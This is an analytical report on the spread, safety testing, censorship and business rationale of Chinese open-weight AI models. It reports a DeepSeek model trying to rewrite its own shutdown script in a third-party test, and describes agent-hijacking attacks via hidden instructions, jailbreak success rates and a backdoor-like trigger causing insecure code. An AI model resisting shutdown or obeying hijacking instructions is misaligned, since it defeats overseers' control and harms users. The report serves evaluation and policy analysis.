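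The text is good evidence that Huawei was selling DeepSeek in South Africa, but it contains no evidence that South Africans were buying it. It reports "significant interest from South African organisations" without naming any that had bought the service, and its three success stories, SiliconFlow, SiliconStorm and China Travel International, are all Chinese.

Reports from Kenya also have headlines about adoption but describe sales pitches. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Surge in Africa Reveals China's AI Power Grab* reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg article, in which a Huawei manager pitches DeepSeek to technology executives at the Nairobi office of Qhala, a start-up. The description of Bloomberg's *Why African Startups Are Embracing DeepSeek* similarly refers to Huawei and DeepSeek "pitching African startups".

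Price is the strongest selling point of Chinese models. ADF Magazine's *China's DeepSeek Chatbot Expansion in Africa Raises Alarms* (2025) reports that DeepSeek charges companies about 94% less than ChatGPT to process requests. The US military's Africa Command publishes the magazine and has a reason to stress DeepSeek's risks, but none to exaggerate its price advantage. The article also quotes James Ong'ang'a, the founder of a Kenyan education company, who avoided DeepSeek because he believed the Chinese government could access users' data.

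Huawei has since widened its plans and intends to use South Africa as a pilot market for its AI programme across the continent, according to ITWeb's *Huawei advances AI solutions in South Africa*. South Africa's science ministry signed a letter of intent with Huawei in 2025 covering cloud computing and AI, according to the South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei* (2026), and the minister was discussing further cooperation in July 2026. A letter of intent is a political commitment rather than a purchase. Neither source gives the number of customers using DeepSeek on Huawei Cloud.

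### Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's users

Measurements exist for DeepSeek's chatbot. Microsoft (2026) uses telemetry, the usage data its software sends back to the company, to estimate how many people in each country use AI. It anonymizes and aggregates the data, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. Microsoft says the measure is imperfect but considers it the best available for comparing countries.

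Capacity's *Microsoft report warns of DeepSeek's rise and a global AI divide* reports that DeepSeek use in Africa was an estimated two to four times as high as in other regions. This multiple doesn't show DeepSeek's share of AI users in Africa. If 3% of AI users elsewhere chose DeepSeek, the African figure would be 6% to 12%, and most Africans who used AI would still be using something else. The estimate alone therefore isn't enough to support Bloomberg's related headline, "China's DeepSeek Is Beating Out OpenAI and Google in Africa".

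DeepSeek's market share was highest in countries with few alternatives, because American companies restrict their services there or the government limits foreign technology. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba. The markets in Belarus and Cuba were small, since few people there used AI. Use of DeepSeek stayed low in North America and Europe.

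DeepSeek was common in many countries where Huawei and other Chinese companies sold phones with it as the default chatbot. Its use there is weaker evidence about open-weight models, because people who use the chatbot already on their phones probably don't know that DeepSeek publishes its weights, and the app would work the same way if it didn't. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's growth to accessibility, which includes both these phone deals and free access. Open weights helped indirectly, because phone makers and cloud companies are free to run the model and offer it to their customers.

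Microsoft's estimates probably miss people who use Chinese models through programs on their employers' own servers. The Kenyan insurer's staff, for example, use Qwen this way, and nothing in their program would identify it to Microsoft as a Chinese AI product.

### HP, AstraZeneca and American companies

In its marketing, Alibaba presents the American computer maker HP and the British-Swedish drug company AstraZeneca as clients that use Qwen in their business. Meinhardt and colleagues cite both examples and identify Alibaba as the source. Both companies have large operations in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services, so these contracts may show foreign companies adapting to the Chinese market. They would be stronger evidence of a global lead if they concerned offices outside China, such as those in California or Cambridge.

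The best-documented government users in the brief are also Chinese. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies in China had integrated DeepSeek's models into their systems, some on their own premises. Chinese state media reported that these agencies worked with local partners to adapt the models and sent feedback to DeepSeek.

The brief says that American firms, from large technology companies to prominent start-ups, are "widely adopting" Chinese open-weight models, but it doesn't name any. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service assistant, and he called the model fast and cheap. Airbnb also used models from OpenAI and Google. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular tool for programmers, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot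 AI's Kimi K2.5. Its launch announcement had not mentioned Kimi, so other companies may well use Chinese models without saying so.

Manus, a start-up whose software agent carries out tasks such as research and travel planning, is a weaker example of foreign adoption because it began as a Chinese company and only later moved to Singapore. One of its founders, Ji Yichao, said in March 2025 that the agent used Anthropic's Claude together with fine-tuned versions of Qwen. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December. Because the agent also ran on an American model, the purchase is weak evidence that Meta, the maker of Llama, had come to depend on Qwen, though it is sometimes cited as such.

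Claims that other companies are adopting Chinese models come from people who profit from the trend. In Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026), Cynthia Zhang, who runs a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, says Harvey and Genspark are building their own models on Chinese open ones. Harvey makes AI for lawyers, and Genspark is an agent company. Zhang says both want to depend less on suppliers of closed models, but the article includes no confirmation from either company. She also says Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs open models for other businesses, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. That total includes any revenue from American and European models, so it isn't an estimate of spending on Chinese ones.

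Zhang argues that large companies want control of their AI and don't want to build on someone else's platform, and that open weights let them train a model on their own data. Airbnb and Cursor fit this account reasonably well. The same reasons would apply to a good American open model, which suggests that some of these companies would switch if one appeared. Hugging Face reported in its Spring survey that Western organisations were increasingly looking for commercially usable alternatives to Chinese models.

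Surveys have not established how common foreign adoption of Chinese models is. No company in the South Korean survey reported using Chinese AI services, but the congressional report found wide use in the United States. The evidence for Europe is mostly Microsoft's low estimates of DeepSeek chatbot use, which exclude companies that run DeepSeek's models themselves.

### Three ways to run a Chinese model

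Meinhardt and colleagues argue that open Chinese models can make countries less dependent on American companies and more dependent on Chinese ones. Their argument depends on who operates the model. The Kenyan insurer, for example, could run the same Qwen weights on its own servers, with an American or European cloud company it trusts, or on Alibaba's cloud.

| | The user's own machines | A trusted cloud provider | A Chinese company's app or cloud |
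|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The user | The cloud provider | The Chinese company, possibly in China |
| Who can cut off service | Nobody from outside | The cloud provider; for some models, also the developer through its licence | The Chinese company, or a government that orders it to stop |
| How the user can leave | Replace the model | Move the same model to another provider | Move to another provider if the weights are open, and transfer the data |
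| What still depends on the developer | New versions | New versions and, for some models, permission to host | New versions, price and daily service |

If Alibaba closed, a program on the insurer's own machines would keep answering letters. Alibaba could stop publishing new versions or publish them on worse terms, but it cannot revoke the Apache licence on the insurer's Qwen3 model. In exchange for this independence, the insurer has to buy hardware, keep it running and find staff who can do so. People's Daily also recommends local deployment for users with strict privacy needs, so the two sides agree on this point.

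If the insurer uses a trusted cloud provider, the provider handles the letters under its own country's laws and can raise its prices or end the contract. The insurer can then take the same weights elsewhere, which a customer of a closed model can't do. This ability to switch providers is the strongest argument that open models reduce dependence on American companies. Meinhardt and colleagues write that using a trusted cloud provider, like running the model locally, greatly reduces the risk that data will reach China.

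The licences that Moonshot AI and Alibaba introduced in 2026 for their strongest models can leave foreign users dependent on the developer. If Moonshot AI refused or withdrew a hosting company's permission to sell access to Kimi K3, that company's customers could lose the service even if every server were in Frankfurt. This mainly affects users who want the most powerful models.

In the last arrangement, the Chinese company controls the data, which may go to China, where the government or a competitor could access it. Ong'ang'a's objection applies to this arrangement but not to running DeepSeek's weights on a server in Nairobi, which he could have done without sending DeepSeek anything. ADF Magazine blurs this distinction when it warns about companies that use DeepSeek "as the foundation for their own AI chatbots", because such companies may or may not send their requests to China.

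Huawei Cloud belongs in the same category even when its data centre is in the customer's own country. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that dependence grows with the number of parts that come from one supplier. A South African company, for example, might get its network, servers, cloud storage and model from Huawei. The model would be the easiest part to replace, because the company could download DeepSeek's weights and run them elsewhere. But to leave Huawei, it would also have to move its documents, rebuild the software around the model and perhaps retrain its staff.

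SEA-LION supports this reading. AI Singapore has moved between Meta's, Google's, Alibaba's and Switzerland's models within a few years, because it keeps its own training data and can use it with any base model. Each move takes money and effort, and version 4.5 is tied more closely to Alibaba than earlier versions were because it was distilled from a larger Qwen model. But Alibaba cannot shut SEA-LION down.

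DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) reports that the US government wants to export a "full AI technology stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to stop rivals from making its allies dependent on "foreign adversary technology". A country that bought the whole stack would depend on American suppliers in the way that Meinhardt and colleagues describe for Huawei's customers. Microsoft's figures for Cuba and Belarus show what users do when American services are unavailable or restricted.

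### Government restrictions on DeepSeek

Several governments have acted against DeepSeek, mostly against its app. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app in January 2025 because it found the company's answers about personal data inadequate. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices the following month, and American states including Texas and New York have also banned it from theirs. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores, arguing that it sent users' data to China unlawfully.

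These restrictions on DeepSeek respond to concerns about data and security, though outside tests address security more directly. They show that official distrust of DeepSeek is common among allies of the United States, but not that these countries reject Chinese open-weight models. A company can still download Qwen and run it in its own office in a country whose civil servants may not open DeepSeek on their phones, so downloads of Chinese models can rise there despite the ban.

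Microsoft itself treats DeepSeek's app and its model weights differently. It bars its employees from using the app, but has sold access to R1 on its Azure cloud since January 2025. On Azure, Microsoft rather than DeepSeek runs the model and holds the data.

Restrictions can still reduce use beyond the devices they cover. If the government has warned against a brand, a bank's legal department may reject its models wherever they are hosted. In Yicai Global's article, the lawyer Gu Zhaoqin calls data compliance a major obstacle for Chinese AI companies abroad, and attributes it partly to real concerns about privacy and partly to protectionism. This obstacle would affect DeepSeek's and Alibaba's own services more than open weights run by others.

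### Countries that fund their own models

Some governments don't want to rely mainly on Chinese or American AI models. South Korea's government chose five organisations in 2025 to develop competitive national models: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. Hugging Face reports that three South Korean models were trending on its platform at the same time in February 2026.

South Korea still depends on foreign models, and its developers build nearly half of their derivative models on Chinese ones. In March 2026, the country also made a data-centre agreement with the American start-up Reflection AI, which is to bring the company's open-weight models to South Korea. A national model gives public institutions an alternative if a foreign supplier becomes unacceptable, but private developers can keep using whichever models work best.

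A Swiss public project released Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, training data and training code, according to the OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are. This makes Apertus open-source in the strict sense, unlike Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma.

AI Singapore released its adaptation of the Swiss model Apertus, described in *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026), in February 2026. Apertus has obvious attractions for a programme that wants models under local control. Six months after its release, however, the adaptation had about a tenth as many downloads as the Qwen versions. AI Singapore did not use Apertus for version 4.5 of SEA-LION, which launched in May.

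## Outside tests of security, safety and censorship

Chinese developers publish little about how safe their models are. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results at launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately, and the review didn't cover American developers, so it can't show whether they do better. Most public knowledge of these Chinese models' safety therefore comes from outside testers, above all CAISI.

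### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, after the White House's AI Action Plan directed it to study leading Chinese models. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

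According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. In December CAISI listed eight of the scores next to its results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking:

| Benchmark | Field | Best US model | gpt-oss (US, open-weight) | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 66.7% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5% | 49.5% | 40.0% |
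| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 66.7% | 42.6% | 54.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Science and knowledge | 90.2% | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| MMMLU | Science and knowledge | 87.7% | 77.7% | 82.2% |
| GPQA | Science and knowledge | 86.9% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8% | 82.3% | 86.2% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9% | 72.9% | 77.6% |

DeepSeek V3.1 trailed the best closed model on all eight benchmarks but beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of them. CAISI's announcement that DeepSeek "lags behind" is therefore compatible with a Chinese lead among open models, except in cyber tasks, where gpt-oss was ahead.

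CAISI also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for low cost. It found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, performed similarly at 35% lower cost on average. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many tokens to finish a task.

That result did not hold in April 2026, when CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

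For V4 Pro, CAISI combined its benchmarks with a method from school testing. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))*

CAISI then converts ability to an Elo scale like Arena's, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

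CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own report had implied a lag of about two months. The estimates differed because V4 Pro did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had left out, including private ones. CAISI's estimate is more believable because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance. CAISI published no security or censorship results for V4 Pro at the time.

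### The factor of 12

The brief's factor of 12 comes from CAISI's test of agent hijacking, not jailbreaking. A jailbreak is an attack by the user, while a hijacked agent works against its user by following instructions that somebody else has hidden in an email or a document. If the Kenyan insurer let its claims program open attachments and send messages by itself, a dishonest claimant could try to hijack it. The insurer has much less reason to worry that its own staff will jailbreak the program.

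In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The brief does not mention that hijacking was a problem. Meinhardt and colleagues also took a figure that CAISI gave only for R1-0528 and applied it to DeepSeek's models in general. CAISI called R1-0528 the most secure of DeepSeek's models, so the others presumably did worse.

A ratio also doesn't show how often the attacks worked, since rates of 12% and 1% give the same ratio as 96% and 8%. The jailbreak result is more informative because it gives both rates, 94% and 8%.

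An earlier private test had a similar result. In early 2025, researchers from the network company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them (Fortune, 2025). Other leading models resisted at least some.

### Does the gap hold for GLM, Kimi and Qwen?

CAISI's 2025 security results covered only one Chinese company. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) extended the tests to that model and compared it with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.2 did far better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 had.

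For the hijacking test, CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination of model, route and malicious goal. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The automated search covered only one goal and one route, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" the more robust open model.

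GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to develop working exploits in ten agent tasks with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, examined Kimi K3 with CAISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks either.

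| Family | Agent hijacking | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-0528 was 12 times as vulnerable as US models; V4 was probably weaker than GLM-5.2 | R1-0528 complied with 94% after a jailbreak |
| Kimi | K2.6 was probably weaker than GLM-5.2 | K3 attempted offensive cyber tasks |
| GLM | GLM-5.2 resisted all the public attacks | GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but attempted exploits and answered more biological questions than US models |
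| Qwen | No result | No result |

Not all Chinese models share the extreme weakness that CAISI found in DeepSeek's 2025 models, though GLM and probably Kimi still trail the closed American models by a smaller margin. These evaluations don't establish how Qwen compares, which is a limitation because Qwen accounts for most downloads of Chinese models and nearly all their derivatives.

The Chinese state research institute CAICT rated 15 models in July 2025, of which nine were from Qwen, four from GLM and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT put one model in its safest category, three at low risk and nine at medium risk. The other two were presumably rated at a higher risk. CAICT published most of its test results without naming the models, so they are little help to someone choosing between Qwen and a rival.

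In its 2026 comparison with American models, CAISI downloaded the Chinese weights and ran them on its own servers with no extra protection, but it tested the closed American models with their developers' filters in place. The comparison fairly tests what a customer gets by self-hosting GLM-5.2 or by paying for Claude, but it is a poor way to judge which developer trains the safer model.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a November 2026 test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

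### Safeguards that users can remove

Anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, and this applies to gpt-oss as much as to Qwen or DeepSeek. CAISI therefore describes its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* likewise says that no lab can enforce a guardrail once the weights are public.

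A determined criminal could strip the refusals from an American open model too, which weakens the jailbreak figures as an argument against Chinese models in particular. The figures still matter to companies that offer a chatbot to the public and don't want customers to talk it into something embarrassing or illegal. Hijacking is different because companies that run agents have no reason to remove the protection against it.

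For deliberate misuse, a model's abilities matter more than its refusals. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result applies to small, badly protected systems.

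On a test of exploit development, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same test, so differences of a few points mean little.

Open models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. UK AISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months before it. UK AISI warns that the shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare.

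Under a policy DeepSeek released on 3 December 2026, a model that passes review for the company's own app and paid interface needs a separate approval before its weights are published. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with the leading closed models. This is sensible because a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already free, but it also lets each company justify its release by pointing to the previous one.

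### An American tester of Chinese models

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary used the DeepSeek evaluation to promote American AI. That is a good reason to distrust how the results were presented. The main findings compare DeepSeek mostly with the best closed models, and the cost comparison used only one American model. CAISI's researchers were more careful than the secretary and called their results preliminary and limited to the fields they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

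It is a weaker reason to distrust the measurements. CAISI has since published several results unfavorable to American companies, including V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Cisco, which tested R1, is a company rather than a government body, but it is also American. CAICT's ratings are harder to dismiss, because a Chinese state institute has no obvious interest in making Chinese models look risky.

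Politics may have had more influence on timing. In Just Security, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department writes that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results were held for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. By that account, for most of 2025 companies were deciding whether to adopt R1 without seeing test results that the US government already had. By contrast, the assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain came out a week after the model's launch.

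### How Chinese content rules enter a model

The Washington Times (2025) reports that a 2023 Chinese government directive requires AI developers to teach their models "core socialist values". Developers must also register any model they want to offer legally in China. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that such rules affect every stage of development, from collecting and cleaning the training data to the final fine-tuning.

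If the developer leaves articles about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre out of the pretraining data, the model may never learn much about it. If most of the remaining text about Taiwan comes from official accounts, the model will tend to reproduce them. In fine-tuning, the developer can add examples that answer sensitive questions with a refusal or the government's position.

An app can also use a separate program that checks questions and answers and blocks some of them. That program stays on the company's servers when somebody downloads the model, but the downloaded weights still contain what the model learned in training. The security firm Promptfoo put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek in January 2025 and concluded that the Chinese Communist Party's restrictions were present "even in the open-source model".

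Researchers have reproduced part of this process. In an experiment that Fortune (2026) described in August, they retrained a model on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text and asked it whether China is an autocracy. The original model had answered yes, but the retrained one called China democratic, using the party's term "people's democracy".

American models absorb some of this too, since they also learn from Chinese text. The same researchers asked closed models political questions in Chinese and in English. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the one in English 68.8% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 84% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

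CAISI's results also varied by language. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it used a larger set of questions and measured the average share of the party's talking points that the answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored of the Chinese models CAISI had tested, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. It was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. A German or Kenyan company using Kimi would therefore encounter far fewer of these talking points than a company in Taiwan.

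Adopters can also train much of the censorship out of a model. Meinhardt and colleagues cite investigations that found it fairly easy to remove, and they note that many companies are not put off by it. It is unlikely to matter much to the Kenyan insurer, since few insurance claims involve subjects such as the status of Taiwan. But a school that used the same model to help pupils with history essays would have good reason to check for it.

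### NewsGuard's 60%

Five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time in an audit by NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025, *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*). This is the most quoted figure on the subject. NewsGuard tested Baidu's Ernie, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao. It asked them in English and Mandarin about ten false claims from state-affiliated Chinese media, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. The claims were about subjects including Taiwan's elections, relations with the United States and the South China Sea.

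NewsGuard used only ten claims, so replacing two or three with easier or harder ones could change the 60% considerably. It also chose claims that Beijing was actively promoting. The figure is therefore a failure rate on hard cases and doesn't show how often a chatbot gives false answers in ordinary use, or even to ordinary questions about China.

A failure could also be a refusal. A chatbot that won't discuss Taiwan, for example, is censored but isn't spreading a false claim about it. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a later NewsGuard audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims 53% of the time and ten Western ones 24%. NewsGuard attributes the gap mainly to Chinese chatbots declining to answer. The audit again used ten claims, taken from Chinese state media and pro-China social media accounts (Mediaweek, *Study*,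 2026).

In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) audited 11 leading Western chatbots and found that they repeated pro-China false claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. NewsGuard attributes the difference to the sources available in each language.

The Decoder used the 60% to argue that anyone who runs a Chinese model is "automatically pulling Chinese propaganda into their own AI systems". NewsGuard's audit can't support that, because it tested chatbots rather than weights on a user's own server. A chatbot's answers may also depend on the company's filters and on what it finds online. The concern is real, since Promptfoo found that some of the bias is in the weights. But CAISI, which has the best measurements of that bias, found 7% for Kimi in English, far below 60%.

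### Backdoors

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour deliberately trained into it that appears only under a particular condition. For example, a model might write sound code except when a user mentions a certain government agency. Meinhardt and colleagues write that there is "no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors for advanced AI systems". They expect speculation to continue because of earlier cases involving Chinese technology, such as Hikvision's surveillance equipment.

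The finding that most resembles a backdoor comes from the American security company CrowdStrike. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* compared R1's code for ordinary requests with its code for requests containing politically sensitive words, and linked those words to security flaws. CrowdStrike also tested two Western open models and the version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The Llama version often had even stronger biases than R1. Because its base model came from Meta, it probably learned them from R1's outputs, which suggests that distillation can transfer this kind of flaw from a Chinese model to an American one.

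The flaws are a practical problem whatever caused them, but they are weak evidence of sabotage. Someone planting a backdoor would be unlikely to tie it to the words that foreign testers try first. It seems more likely that training R1 to avoid certain subjects also made it worse at unrelated tasks that mention them, though the pattern alone can't prove this either.

The House Homeland Security Committee warned in November 2026 that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". The warning is correct, and the problem exists with any model. Testing reveals a backdoor only if the tester happens on the condition that triggers it, and there are far too many possible conditions to try them all.

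Open weights make it easier to search a model for hidden behaviour. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that open release allows better scrutiny, and DeepSeek gives the same reason for publishing its models. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers without going through Z.ai, and researchers can retrain an open model to see how its answers change. The researchers who retrained a model on state-scripted text could not repeat that experiment on OpenAI's or Anthropic's systems, so they could only ask those systems questions. But open weights don't include the training data, where the examples that taught a model a hidden behaviour would be easiest to find.

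## Policy and business documents on why weights are released

Publishing a model's weights helps outsiders study it, but the developer has to recover the cost of training some other way. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, put that cost at around $200 million for a frontier open-weight model in 2026. Meinhardt and colleagues write that Chinese developers hope to steer users of their free models towards paid products, and that it is not yet clear how lucrative this will be.

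### What the companies sell

Alibaba has the clearest business case for releasing weights, because it is China's leading cloud provider. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, says open models "drive demand for AI", and therefore for the computing power that Alibaba rents out. The Kenyan insurer, for example, might become a customer if it outgrew its own servers. Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 34% year on year in the quarter to September 2025, and its AI-related revenue at least doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute a significant part of this growth to developers who build on free Qwen models. That is plausible, but the revenue also comes from customers who rent servers for other reasons or would have chosen Alibaba anyway.

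DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large clouds. They sell access to their models, which otherwise run on other companies' clouds or clients' own machines. Z.ai's flagship model, GLM, was still closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who directs the company's product strategy, said its leaders changed their minds because DeepSeek's R1 showed that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its paid interface. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis, Cheung and Wang (2026) quote him on a second reason, that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Being open for this second reason brings Z.ai less income, because an American company that runs GLM on its own servers pays Z.ai nothing.

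DeepSeek has been under less pressure to earn money because the hedge fund High-Flyer financed it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". DeepSeek has acted accordingly, releasing V4 Pro under the MIT licence in the same summer that Moonshot AI and Alibaba restricted commercial use of their best models.

Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, has been franker about commercial motives. In March 2024, when his company's models were closed, he said publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational and only laggards might do it. After releasing Kimi K2 in 2025, he said openness did not improve the base model but helped to find customers, such as a start-up that trains a legal assistant on top of the model. The licence for Kimi K3 allows Moonshot AI to ask large hosting companies for a share of their revenue.

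MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day. The USCC takes this as a sign that investors are confident in the commercial potential of China's open ecosystem. The listing shows that giving models away did not deter investors. But a share price reflects hopes about everything a company might sell, so it can't show that the open models were making money.

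Better evidence on revenue is discouraging so far. Cynthia Zhang, the Hong Kong investor, told Yicai Global that Chinese developers' sales were growing rapidly but were unlikely to match OpenAI's and Anthropic's soon. Open models from all countries brought in about 4% or less of revenue on OpenRouter and Vercel, and some of that went to the companies that run the models rather than those that trained them.

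### Cheap training and scarce chips

Kotasthane and colleagues offer several explanations for the Chinese industry as a whole, starting with low costs. They cite DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1, but that covers only the last stage, which turned an existing model into one that reasons. Their own estimate of $200 million for a frontier model in 2026 is a better guide. Chinese labs may still spend much less than American ones, which makes a free release easier to afford but doesn't by itself give them a reason to choose one.

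Competition is a better reason for releasing weights. A lab unlikely to sell the best closed model loses little by publishing its weights, and a free model that is good enough for most work forces its rivals to lower their prices. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI said of Chinese companies, "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share." Like Yang's remark about laggards, this implies that a Chinese company that took the lead would have less reason to stay open.

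The shortage of advanced chips may also be a reason to release weights, because a lab that publishes them can reach users it lacks the computing power to serve. According to Cheung and Wang, Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Webster also writes that Chinese labs struggle to serve their users while training their next models.

Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation. They point to unused capacity in Chinese data centres and argue that if a chip shortage were the main reason for releasing weights, the companies with the most chips would keep their models closed. But Alibaba, which has the most chips, also publishes the most models.

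Their second argument is good evidence about Alibaba but not about the start-ups. Alibaba has a cloud business to promote, so it would have reason to publish weights even with plenty of chips. Moonshot AI has no such business, and it ran short of capacity after launching K3. The USCC reports that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because idle servers in remote provinces may not have the chips needed for a model with trillions of parameters. Scarcity probably contributed to the start-ups' decisions to publish weights, even if it doesn't explain the whole industry's.

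### Flagships that stayed closed

Chinese companies do not always release their models' weights. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max and sold access to it. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish everything, while managers cared more about revenue from paid access. Cheung and Wang write that this dispute may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren.

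In August, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but required companies that would compete with its own services to get permission. This looks like a compromise between the two sides, though Alibaba may have had other reasons. A TechNode headline on 4 December reported the release of Qwen4-35B-A3B. A model of that size is useful to many developers but is not the kind of flagship that Alibaba's managers had wanted to sell. Whether Alibaba also publishes the largest Qwen4 will be a better test of its intentions.

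### What the government's plans encourage

China's government had promoted open-source technology long before it had language models to promote. Four documents from 2017 to 2025 set out its position:

| Document | Date | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | 2017 | Open-source platforms and cooperation between companies, universities and government |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Open-source AI shared across borders, and help for developing countries |
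| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Shared development and equal rights to develop and use AI |
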